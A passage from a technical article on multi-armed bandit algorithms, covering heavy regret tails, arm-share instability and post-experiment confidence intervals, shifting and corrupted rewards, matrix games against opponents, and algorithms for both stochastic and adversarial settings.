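| 3 | (0.999, 0.01) | 0.999 |

Arms 1 and 3 are hard to tell apart because their means differ by only 0.001. Comparing them directly takes about 2 million × ln T plays of arm 3. Each play adds 0.001 to regret, for a total of about 2,000 ln T. But arm 3 can be better than arm 1 only if the second component of θ is above 0.1, and playing arm 2 measures that component directly. About 200 ln T plays of arm 2 are enough to rule this out. Each adds 1 to regret, for a total of about 200 ln T.

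An optimistic learner does not use this shortcut. Even with a tight confidence bound, it stops playing arm 2 after about 2 ln T plays, when the upper bound on that arm's mean falls below 1. Those plays provide only one-hundredth of the evidence it needs, so it has to get nearly all the rest from arm 3. Thompson sampling stops for a similar reason, because its draws almost never make arm 2 look best. Moving arm 3 closer to arm 1 increases the regret of the direct comparison without changing the regret of the shortcut.

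Lattimore and Szepesvári's own algorithm estimates the gaps, calculates which set of plays would separate the arms with the least regret, and switches to UCB if later data contradict the estimates. It attains the best long-run constant, but they call it "extraordinarily naive" and do not claim that it works well at practical horizons. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same long-run goal with a form of information-directed sampling, which can choose a poor arm for the information it provides.

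## What does average regret hide?

Two algorithms with the same average regret can differ in how often a run has very high regret and in how they divide their plays between equally good arms. Algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins constant, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, have rare runs with enormous regret. When two arms are equally good, UCB1 eventually plays them about equally often, whereas Thompson sampling may play either one almost all the time. An uneven split doesn't add to regret, but it makes ordinary confidence intervals computed from the results unreliable.

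### Rare runs with very high regret

In most runs, regret stays fairly close to its average. For two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a gap of 1 between their means, the regret of Thompson sampling or a well-tuned UCB method over a long horizon of T rounds is approximately normal, with mean 2 ln T and variance 8 ln T. At 10,000 rounds, the mean is about 18 and the standard deviation is about 9.

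Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied the runs that this approximation misses. Let R be the regret of a single run, counting each play of an inferior arm at its gap. For normal rewards, they proved that every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins constant satisfies

$$P(R > x) \approx \frac1x$$

for x between any small power of T and a fixed fraction of T, where ≈ ignores constant and logarithmic factors. The tail is about as heavy as logarithmic average regret allows. Regret ten times as large is roughly a tenth as likely, so the rare disasters still contribute only a logarithmic amount to the average. They dominate the average of squared regret, however, which grows almost as fast as T or faster.

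In the running example, such a run can occur under KL-UCB, without its ln ln t term, if A's first n plays all fail. A's index in round t is then $1 - t^{-1/n}$, which stays below 0.5 until round $2^n$. B's average settles near 0.5, so the learner rarely returns to A before then. If n is 13, the learner plays B in almost all of the first 8,200 or so rounds, for a regret of more than 800. The chance that A's first 13 plays all fail is $0.4^{13}$, or about 1 in 150,000.

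As under Thompson sampling, each further failure doubles the wait and has a probability of 0.4. A wait of x rounds takes $\log_2 x$ failures, which have a probability of

$$0.4^{\log_2 x} = x^{-1.32}.$$

Fan and Glynn's formula for yes-or-no arms gives the same tail exponent, −1.32. The tail is therefore somewhat lighter than 1/x in the running example, but the exponent approaches −1 as the two means move closer together. With normal rewards, the exponent is −1 regardless of the gap between the means, because rewards have no lower bound and a few extremely low ones can have the same effect as a long run of failures.

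Very high regret hardly ever comes from overrating the inferior arm. Every play of B gives the learner another chance to correct its average, so B would have to stay lucky for a number of plays proportional to T. Bad luck on A needs only about ln T plays, because the learner then stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. (EXP3's large swings have another source, its importance-weighted loss estimates.)

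### When the reward model is slightly wrong

A tail exponent of −1 is the borderline for logarithmic average regret. If bad luck is any more common than the algorithm assumes, average regret can grow as a power of T. Suppose the learner assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. For KL-UCB and for Thompson sampling with normal draws, Fan and Glynn showed that the exponent becomes $-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. When the true variance is larger than assumed, average regret then grows at least about as fast as

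$$T^{\,1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is $\sqrt T$. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed, it is $T^{0.17}$, which, ignoring constants, overtakes $\ln T$ only after several million rounds. So a small error matters mainly over very long horizons.

Correlation between an arm's successive rewards does similar harm, because a bad start then tends to continue. In the next table, the best arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall and the second-best 70 per cent. The best arm's chance of success depends on its previous result, but KL-UCB treats the rewards as independent.

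| Best arm's success rate after a failure | After a success | Tail exponent | Average regret grows at least roughly like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.34 | ln T |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | −1.00 | borderline |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.76 | $T^{0.24}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.58 | $T^{0.42}$ |

As data accumulate, the algorithm corrects a wrong prior that rules nothing out, but it never updates its assumed noise level or its assumption of independence, so errors from those assumptions persist.

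### The price of a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy multiplies by 1 + b the amount of evidence KL-UCB requires before it neglects an arm. This multiplies both the tail exponent and the leading term of average regret by the same factor. With b = 1, the leading term in the running example rises from 4.9 ln T to 9.8 ln T. Arm A must now fail on its first 26 pulls, rather than its first 13, to go unplayed for as long, and the chance of that is about 1 in 20 billion.

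For any algorithm, if the exponent is −(1 + b) or lower on every problem in a class, average regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. In return, the learner keeps logarithmic regret on normal rewards whose variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed value, and it can tolerate some correlation.

Some of UCB1's high average regret comes from extra exploration that makes a bad run less likely. For rewards between 0 and 1, its wide bonus corresponds to b = 3 in the version of this remedy based on Hoeffding's inequality, so its tail exponent is −4 or lower. Its leading term in the running example is 20 ln T, four times that of UCB with the smallest bonus.

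*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, April 2026) extends the analysis to the form of KL-UCB that compares whole reward distributions. It proves that the probability of playing the second-best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x. The bound holds for any rewards in a known range, and for heavy-tailed rewards if the learner knows a suitable limit on their extremes. When rewards take finitely many known values, the paper gives the exact exponent of the tail. For the broader classes, the true tail may be lighter than the bound.

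They leave Thompson sampling to future work. Fan and Glynn's results already show that its tail exponent in the running example lies between −1.32 and −1, so its tail is at least as heavy as KL-UCB's.

### How algorithms divide plays between equal arms

*A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) reports 20,000 simulated runs, each with 10,000 rounds of choosing between two identical coins. UCB1 usually divided its plays fairly evenly. Thompson sampling gave the first coin anywhere from almost none to almost all of the plays, depending on the run.

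UCB1 plays two nearly equal arms about equally often because each arm's bonus depends on its play count. When both averages are close to the same mean, the indices can be equal only if the bonuses are, which requires equal play counts. Chance also moves the averages, but as play continues these shifts become smaller than the bonuses. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that each arm's share of plays tends to one half whenever the gap is small compared with $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, which is about 0.03 at 10,000 rounds. Convergence is very slow because the typical deviation shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln\ln T/\ln T}$, which falls only from 0.49 to 0.38 between ten thousand and a billion rounds.

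For somewhat larger gaps, the better arm's share λ settles where the difference in bonuses offsets the gap:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}=\Delta\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\ln T}}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 plays the better arm about 58 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.01 and 91 per cent when it is 0.1. Because these shares become predictable, Kalvit and Zeevi could calculate UCB1's worst-case regret for two arms instead of only bounding it. It is about $0.32\sqrt{T\ln T}$ over long horizons. At 10,000 rounds this formula gives 97, whereas the standard proof gives a bound of 858.

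Thompson sampling has no such balancing force. In the extreme case where both arms always succeed, the Beta version plays arm 1 with probability

$$\frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}$$

after $n_1$ plays of arm 1 and $n_2$ of arm 2. An arm with 30 of the first 40 plays gets the next one with probability 0.74, so an early lead tends to persist. Arm 1's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the game lasts. If both arms always fail, the neglected arm has the advantage instead, and the shares tend to one half. Kalvit and Zeevi proved only these two extremes for Thompson sampling. For ordinary coins, their evidence is the simulation.

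*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) explains the general mechanism with two equally good arms and normal draws. As data accumulate, the difference between the arms' observed average rewards shrinks at the same rate as the spread of the draws. The ratio of the two determines the probability of playing each arm, so chance differences keep affecting which arm is played.

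### Confidence intervals after the experiment

Suppose a clinical trial uses a bandit algorithm to assign two vaccines, and the investigators then want a confidence interval for each vaccine's success rate. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. It assumes that the number of patients given each vaccine was fixed in advance, but here that number depends on the results. Thompson sampling gives fewer patients a vaccine that starts badly, so later results have less chance to raise its low average, while a vaccine that starts well gets more patients and its average moves back towards the true rate. The final averages therefore tend to be too low.

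The usual interval is still valid if the number of plays is nearly predictable. An arm is stable if there are fixed numbers $n^*_T$ such that

$$\frac{N_i(T)}{n^*_T}\to 1$$

in probability as T grows. Lai and Wei introduced this condition in 1982. If $n^*_T$ also grows without limit, the arm's average has an approximately normal error, because the total variance of the noise that goes into it is nearly fixed. The usual interval then has the right coverage in the long run.

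*Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference* (Han, 2026) proves that, under Thompson sampling with normal draws, an arm is stable if and only if it is inferior or is the only best arm. The proof assumes independent noise with the same variance for every arm, and the case of yes-or-no rewards remains open. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but earlier simulations found that shares also stay random when the gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$, or about 0.01 at 10,000 rounds.

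Han also found the distribution of the error for tied arms, which depends only on how many arms share first place. When two arms tie, the middle 95 per cent of observed averages fall between 2.57 standard errors below the true mean and 1.90 above it. A correct interval therefore runs from 1.90 standard errors below the observed average to 2.57 above it. The formula printed in the paper swaps these two distances. By Han's figures, the usual 95 per cent interval covers the mean of a tied arm only about 90 per cent of the time.

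This correction leaves the algorithm and its regret unchanged, but the investigators have to know how many arms are tied. The corrected limits barely change between two and six tied arms, so knowing whether there is a tie matters more than knowing the exact number. If an arm is not tied, using the limits for two tied arms makes its interval about 14 per cent wider than necessary, with coverage of about 97 per cent.

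In work accepted for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Yan and Zhong change the algorithm instead. One version multiplies the variance of every draw by a factor that grows with the horizon, an idea they credit to Halder and colleagues. This makes chance differences between the averages small compared with the spread of the draws. The other adds a UCB-style bonus to every draw. In both versions, tied best arms get equal shares in the long run, every arm is stable, and the usual intervals become valid. The theorems cover any fixed number of arms and independent noise without heavy tails.

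This also increases exploration of inferior arms by roughly the same factor. In theory the factor can grow as slowly as desired, but a slow-growing one may have little effect at practical horizons. In simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, Yan and Zhong got coverage close to 95 per cent with a factor of $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$, which is about 10 at 10,000 rounds. Regret rose less than their bounds suggest, but ordinary Thompson sampling still had the lowest regret.

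UCB methods can also lose stability if their bonuses are too small. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, November 2025) proves that MOSS, kl-UCB++ and several relatives are unstable when all arms are identical. To remove the logarithm from worst-case regret, these methods let the bonus of a heavily played arm shrink to a constant divided by √n, the same order as the random error in its average. If the other arms' averages are slightly low at that point, one arm can keep the highest index for the rest of the run, and the probability of this does not vanish as T grows.

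UCB methods are stable if the bonus, multiplied by √n, stays well above $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T}$, where n is the number of times the arm has been played. For noise of variance 1, that threshold is about 2.1 at 10,000 rounds. The multiplied bonus is 4.3 for UCB1, but for MOSS with two arms it falls to 0.8 once an arm has been played 2,500 times. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with two identical arms, the usual confidence intervals contained the true mean too rarely for every unstable method tested. UCB1 avoids this problem but brings back the factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ in worst-case regret. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether any optimistic algorithm can be stable and still achieve worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

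## What happens when rewards shift or an opponent chooses them?

When rewards change over time, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the same arm stays best throughout. EXP3 handles such shifts well, but its guarantee only compares it with always playing one fixed arm. That is a weak standard if the best arm changes or an opponent reacts to the learner's choices.

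### When all rewards move together

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, ran the same algorithms in two environments. They varied the number of arms and the reward gaps between them, and repeated each experiment 100 times with up to 10 million rounds per run.

The first environment was an ordinary stochastic problem, with a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 − Δ)/2 for all the others. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. A version of Tsallis-INF, the paper's own algorithm for both stochastic and adversarial environments, was close behind. UCB1 and EXP3 did clearly worse, with roughly equal regret.

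In the second environment, all the means jumped up and down together:

| Phase | Mean reward of the best arm | Mean reward of the others |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 − Δ |
| Low | Δ | 0 |

The two phases alternated, each lasting 1.6 times as long as the one before. The best arm and its lead never changed, yet UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret. EXP3 and Tsallis-INF were barely affected. Zimmert and Seldin believed this was the first clear experimental evidence that Thompson sampling is unsuitable for adversarial environments.

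Both methods fail because they compare averages from different phases. Suppose two arms have success rates 0.1 apart, so that in high phases A always succeeds and B succeeds 90 per cent of the time. When a high phase begins, each arm has had 1,000 plays and 500 successes. If UCB1 plays B first and B succeeds, B's average starts to climb, while A's stays at 0.5 because the learner isn't playing it. After 500 plays of B in this phase, B's average alone is about 0.63, already above A's index of 0.625. The learner has no evidence that A would now succeed every time.

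Thompson sampling plays both arms at first, but the arm that gets more plays improves its average faster and so gets still more. If B reaches 0.63 while A is at 0.5, A's draw exceeds B's less than once in a billion rounds. Randomising doesn't help, because the posterior assumes fixed means and 1,000 plays have made it very narrow. When rewards fall, Thompson sampling instead overrates a neglected arm, which keeps its high average from the better phase while the average of the arm being played drops.

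These mistakes add a lot of regret because the phases keep growing. When a phase ends, it makes up 37.5 per cent of all rounds so far. A learner that spends the whole phase on B therefore averages nearly 0.04 regret per round over the entire game, however long the game has lasted.

EXP3 avoids the problem by estimating every arm's loss in every round. Its totals for A and B always cover the same rounds, and B's estimated total grows by an average of 0.1 more per round than A's in both phases.

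A Bayesian learner can also avoid it with a better model. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulated two arms whose mean rewards depended on a fast-moving shock common to both and a slower shock specific to each. In one example of 1,000 rounds, both means varied widely but the best arm changed only five times. When Thompson sampling used a correct model of the shocks, its regret depended on how fast the separate shocks moved and hardly at all on the common one. The learner had to know how the shocks behave, which a company might estimate from earlier experiments.

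### When the best arm changes

Suppose the means in the running example swap after 5,000 rounds, so that A falls to 0.5 and B rises to 0.6. Each arm then earns 5,500 on average over the game, while a player who switched at the right moment would earn 6,000. Playing A throughout gives no pseudo-regret against the best single arm, but earns 500 less than switching. EXP3's guarantee is also relative to the best single arm, so it ensures only about 5,333. Dynamic regret is a more useful measure for problems like this because it compares the learner with the best arm in each round.

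How quickly UCB adapts depends on which arm changes. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. The first two had success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a rate of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 0.9. UCB detected the rise quickly because it had played the third arm little, so that arm's confidence interval was still wide. It detected the fall very slowly. If the third arm had 2,000 plays and an average of 0.875 by round 5,000, its average would need another 7,500 plays to drop to 0.5, but only 5,000 rounds remained.

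A single change in the rewards can cause linear regret. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) give a construction in which the rewards are not random. An example with two arms and 10,000 rounds follows.

1. Both arms pay 0 for the first 1,200 rounds. UCB plays each of them 600 times, because their indices differ only when their play counts do.
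2. From then on, A pays 1 and B pays 0.18. The indices are tied, so the learner plays B first with probability one half.
3. If it does, B's average rises by more than its bonus shrinks. B's index stays above A's for the rest of the game, and the learner loses 0.82 in each of the remaining 8,800 rounds.

Expected regret is therefore about 3,600. A is also the best single arm over the whole game, so EXP3's bound of 167 applies to these rewards. The construction also causes high regret for simpler rules. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that, for any constant exploration rate, a single change can cause epsilon-greedy to incur regret of at least T/8.

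### Forgetting old rewards

When rewards shift, a learner can give old observations less weight. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past play by a factor slightly below 1 in each round. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, uses only the last τ rounds. In both methods, the effective play count shrinks for an arm the learner hasn't played recently, so the arm's bonus grows until the learner tries it again.

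A learner that forgets old rewards has to keep relearning which arm is worse. Garivier and Moulines's formula for the window is $2\sqrt{T\ln T/S}$ for T rounds and S changes, which gives about 607 rounds when T is 10,000 and S is 1. With that window, if observed averages equalled the true means, the method would play B in about one round in six while the means stayed at 0.6 and 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds with no change, its regret would be about 164, compared with about 31 for the same index without a window. A longer window reduces this regret but delays the response to a change.

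EXP3.S, from Auer and colleagues, adapts EXP3 instead. After each round it gives every arm a small share of the total weight, so no arm falls so far behind that it cannot recover quickly. These are the rates for dynamic regret when the learner knows the number of changes S in advance:

| Method | Order of regret | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted UCB | $\sqrt{ST}\,\ln T$ | stochastic rewards between changes, gaps that do not shrink as T grows |
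| Sliding-window UCB | $\sqrt{ST\ln T}$ | the same |
| EXP3.S | $\sqrt{SKT\ln(KT)}$ | any bounded rewards |

If $S$ is unknown, the bound for EXP3.S grows in proportion to $S$ rather than $\sqrt{S}$. Min and Russo point to newer algorithms that adapt to an unknown number of changes. They also show that Thompson sampling with a correct model of the changes has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ counts only changes in which arm is best. If the means drift gradually by a total amount $V$, the corresponding regret rate is $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

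No method can keep logarithmic regret on fixed problems and still respond well to changes. Garivier and Moulines proved that if a learner has regret R when nothing changes, some temporary improvement in an inferior arm causes regret of order at least T/R. A learner with logarithmic regret plays an inferior arm only about ln T times in T rounds, so that arm could become the best for about T/ln T rounds without the learner detecting it. The two regrets balance when both are of order $\sqrt T$.

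Mendelson and Tadmor found a further weakness in sliding windows. For every window length, some problem with at most one change causes regret of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\min\bigl\{T,\;(K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\bigr\}.$$

A learner with a short window does badly when the rewards don't shift but the gap between arms is so small that it keeps forgetting which arm is better. If the window is long, the hard problem is like the one above, where old zeros keep the learner on the wrong arm until they leave the window. EXP3.S has regret of order only $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on all these problems. Garivier and Moulines's better rate for sliding windows doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a gap that stays fixed as T grows.

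In simulations, however, Garivier and Moulines found that discounted and sliding-window UCB recovered from the changes in the three-armed problem faster than EXP3.S did. Both UCB variants also had lower regret in a two-armed problem where one arm's success rate rose and fell smoothly around the other's. EXP3.S is designed for arbitrary rewards, so it reacts more cautiously when rewards are stochastic between changes.

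### Limited corruption

Some environments are almost stochastic. For example, fraudulent clicks might distort a small part of an advertiser's data. In the usual model, an adversary alters stochastic rewards by a total of at most C, where the total is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm.

Even a small C can badly mislead a method that explores as little as possible. In the running example, KL-UCB's regret exceeds 800 if A's first 13 plays all fail. This is very rare by chance, but an adversary who can alter results as they arrive can cause it every time with C = 13.

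Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, trace how algorithms designed for corruption have improved. In the first bound, by Lykouris and colleagues in 2018, the learner's regret included C multiplied by K ln T and by the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. A year later, Gupta and colleagues reduced this term to KC. Zimmert and Seldin's bound for Tsallis-INF is of order

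$$L+\sqrt{C\,L},\qquad L=\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}.$$

In the running example L is 92, so a corruption of 13 adds only about 35, ignoring constants. None of these methods needs to know C. Masoudian and Seldin tightened the logarithm further and showed that, as C grows, the bound rises smoothly to the adversarial rate of $\sqrt{KT}$. The analysis of Tsallis-INF assumes a single best arm before the corruption, although experiments suggest this isn't necessary.

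### Playing against an opponent

Sometimes another player helps determine the rewards. In a zero-sum matrix game, the learner picks a column of a payoff matrix while the opponent picks a row. The learner gains the amount in the entry where the row and column meet, and the opponent loses the same amount. The learner doesn't know the matrix, but after each round it sees the opponent's choice and its own payoff, which may be noisy.

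The best arm may then depend on what the opponent does, so *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) measures regret against the value of the game, the highest average payoff that a player who knew the matrix could guarantee against every opponent, usually by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and each player can guarantee it by choosing each move with probability 1/3. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

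Thompson sampling can fail completely by this measure, as in the example below, which lists the learner's payoffs. The learner knows everything except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal prior probability.

| | Learner plays column 1 | Learner plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays row 1 | r | 0 |
| Opponent plays row 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose r is 1 and the opponent knows it. The opponent always plays row 2, and the learner should always play column 1, so the value of the game is 0. Thompson sampling draws a value for r and plays the strategy that would be best if that value were correct. When it draws 1, it plays column 1. When it draws −1, it chooses each column half the time. It therefore plays column 2 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼ and loses 1 whenever it does. Because the opponent never plays row 1, the learner gets no information about r. Its posterior never changes, and its expected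 regret after T rounds is T/4, or 2,500 after 10,000 rounds.

An optimistic learner would act as if r were 1 and always play column 1. It never learns r either, but it has no regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues' version of UCB computes an upper confidence bound for every entry of the matrix and plays the strategy that would be best if these bounds were the true payoffs. For a game with m rows and K columns, payoffs between 0 and 1 and suitably limited noise, its regret against any opponent is at most

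$$1+2\sqrt{mKT\,\ln(2mKT^2)}.$$

While the confidence bounds hold, the learner's expected shortfall in a round is at most the average amount by which the bound for the entry played exceeds its true payoff. So whenever the learner falls short, it gets data that tighten a bound. Thompson sampling has a similar safeguard in an ordinary bandit problem, where its expected regret in a round can be high only if that round is also expected to provide information about the best arm. An opponent can remove this safeguard by avoiding informative rows.

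EXP3 also has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ against the value, because a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed column must earn nearly the value or more. It doesn't need to see the opponent's moves, and its bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. But O'Donoghue and colleagues found it learned slowly. In rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, UCB clearly beat it over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling did well against a copy of itself but lost heavily to an opponent who knew its strategy and always chose the best response.

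They also tested random games with ten columns and five rows. One opponent, "nature", chose rows from a distribution that changed at random every 50 rounds. The other always played the best response. The table includes ordinary versions of UCB and Thompson sampling that ignored the opponent's moves, as well as K-learning, a Bayesian method that is optimistic in every round. The results are averages over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

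| Method | Mean reward against nature | Negative rewards | Mean reward against best response | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB for matrix games | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling for matrix games | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |
| EXP3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100% |

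Ordinary UCB earned the most against nature, whose moves were not chosen to beat it, and the least against the best-response opponent. The methods built for games earned somewhat less against nature because they also protect against hostile opponents.

Regret against the game's value doesn't count missed chances to exploit a weak opponent. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other moves 20 per cent each, always playing rock wins 0.4 per round on average. EXP3 moves towards rock. A learner that plays the equilibrium averages zero per round but has no regret against the value.

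Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, defend the value of the game as a benchmark. They show that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can force regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best fixed move, but the opponent in their construction loses an amount proportional to $T$, so an opponent who cares about their own winnings would not play this way.

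They also proved that UCB for matrix games is not optimal. Even on an easy 2×2 game, with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, its regret can be of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The opponent plays close to the equilibrium for about half the game. By then the learner has seen some entries four times as often as others, so their bonuses differ, which pushes the learner's strategy away from the equilibrium by about $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$. The opponent then switches to best responses and exploits this error for a number of rounds proportional to $T$.

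Maiti and colleagues' algorithm for 2×2 games reduces regret to order $(\ln T)^2$ when the payoffs are held fixed as T grows. This is close to the logarithmic regret against every opponent that O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured no method could achieve. For larger games, Maiti and colleagues have a comparable guarantee only when the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after each round. Regret against the best fixed column cannot be this low in general, even in 2×2 games.

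### When the opponent reacts

In games that are not zero-sum, low regret against the best fixed arm can lead to a poor result. Suppose that the learner can cooperate or defect, with these rewards:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later one, about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is zero, because cooperating would have earned less against the same opponent moves. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 6,000.

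Policy regret measures this difference by comparing the learner's reward with what the learner would have earned if it had played only the best arm and the opponent had reacted to those plays. Here, always defecting has a policy regret of about 4,000.

A good guarantee on ordinary regret makes the problem worse. Each time the learner cooperates, it earns at least 0.2 less than it would have by defecting in that round. EXP3's regret bound of 167 therefore limits it to an average of about 830 cooperative rounds in 10,000.

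Without limits on the opponent's memory, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. An opponent might secretly choose one of two arms at random, then give a reward of 0 in every round if the learner plays that arm first and 1 in every round otherwise. Whichever arm the learner plays first, it has a 50% chance of never earning a reward. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) therefore studies opponents with more limited ways of reacting.

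The simplest such opponent fixes all rewards in advance but subtracts a penalty whenever the learner changes arms, so each payoff depends only on the current and previous choices. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2016) shows that, with bandit feedback, this raises the lowest possible regret from order $\sqrt T$ to about $T^{2/3}$. A learner can reach this rate by running EXP3 on blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds and playing one arm throughout each block. There are about $T^{2/3}$ blocks, so the total switching penalty is at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The rest of the regret is of order $\sqrt{T^{2/3}} = T^{1/3}$ multiplied by the block length, which is also $T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$.

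### When learners play each other

If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret against their best fixed action, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the learner earns v per round on average and each player's regret is at most ε per round.

1. Against the opponent's actual mix of moves, no fixed column would have earned the learner more than v + ε.
2. Against the learner's mix, no fixed row would have held the learner below v − ε.
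3. The value of the game therefore lies within ε of v, and if both players used their average mixes, neither could gain more than 2ε by changing.

If two players have two actions each and play a million rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, EXP3-IX's regret bound, which holds with probability at least 99 per cent, has a leading term of about 9,200, or 0.0092 per round. Neither player could then gain more than about 0.02 per round by switching from their average mix of actions. The players don't need to know the payoff matrix or see each other's moves.

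This result concerns averages over the whole game, and the players' strategies in individual rounds may never converge. When O'Donoghue and colleagues had two copies of EXP3 play rock-paper-scissors for 1,000 rounds, the strategies kept circling the equilibrium, and each player won for a while and then lost. UCB and K-learning moved towards the equilibrium quickly in the same test.

In games that are not zero-sum, the combined record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain on average by switching to one fixed action if the others' moves stayed the same. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the cooperation game above, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two learners with low regret both end up defecting in nearly every round. Each earns about 0.2 per round, when both could have earned 0.6.

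## Can one algorithm do well in both stochastic and adversarial environments?

One algorithm can do well in both environments if the aim is low pseudo-regret. The Tsallis-INF algorithm has pseudo-regret of order $\log T$ on stochastic problems and $\sqrt{KT}$ against any adversary, and it doesn't need the type of environment or the number of rounds as input. Researchers call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee. No algorithm can achieve both bounds if the adversarial one must hold with high probability, or must cover expected regret against an adaptive adversary.

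### Assuming stochastic rewards and testing for departures

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) posed this question in *The best of both worlds* and gave the first answer, an algorithm called SAO. It treats the rewards as stochastic until the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A simplified version for two arms works as follows.

1. Play each arm with probability ½ until their importance-weighted average rewards differ by at least $24c/\sqrt t$ after t rounds, where c is of order ln T. Let τ be the length of this phase.
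2. From then on, play the apparent winner, but return to the other arm with probability τ/(2t) in round t.
3. After each of these later rounds, test whether the rewards still look stochastic. If a test fails, switch to EXP3.P for the rest of the game.

One test checks that the winner's lead is still about as large as it was at the end of the first phase. The other compares two estimates for each arm, the plain average of its observed rewards and the importance-weighted average over all rounds. These should agree if the arm has a fixed mean, but they diverge if its rewards change over time, because the plain average gives most weight to periods when the learner played the arm often.

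The tests must be strict enough that an adversary who passes them can do little harm, but loose enough that genuine stochastic rewards almost always pass, even though the learner rarely plays the apparently worse arm. The full algorithm achieves this, but with extra logarithmic factors in its regret, which is of order $\sqrt{KT}(\ln T)^{3/2}\ln K$ against an adversary and $(K/\Delta)(\ln T)^2\ln K$ on stochastic problems, where Δ is the smallest gap. Bubeck and Slivkins called it a "theoretical proof of concept". In the running example, the simplified version with c = ln T would need nearly five million rounds to finish its first phase.

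Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, improved this approach. Their algorithm, SAPO, has pseudo-regret of the optimal order log T/Δ on stochastic problems, so it can play an inferior arm only about ln T times. That is too few for reliable tests, so SAPO runs many weak tests, each with a constant chance of error, and switches only after about ln T of them have failed. If the rewards are stochastic, it switches with a probability of only about 1/T. Against an adversary, its pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for a fixed number of arms.

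Both algorithms need to know the horizon, and neither can switch back. A brief early disturbance can therefore leave the learner using EXP3.P even if the rewards are stochastic from then on.

### Starting from EXP3 and adding exploration

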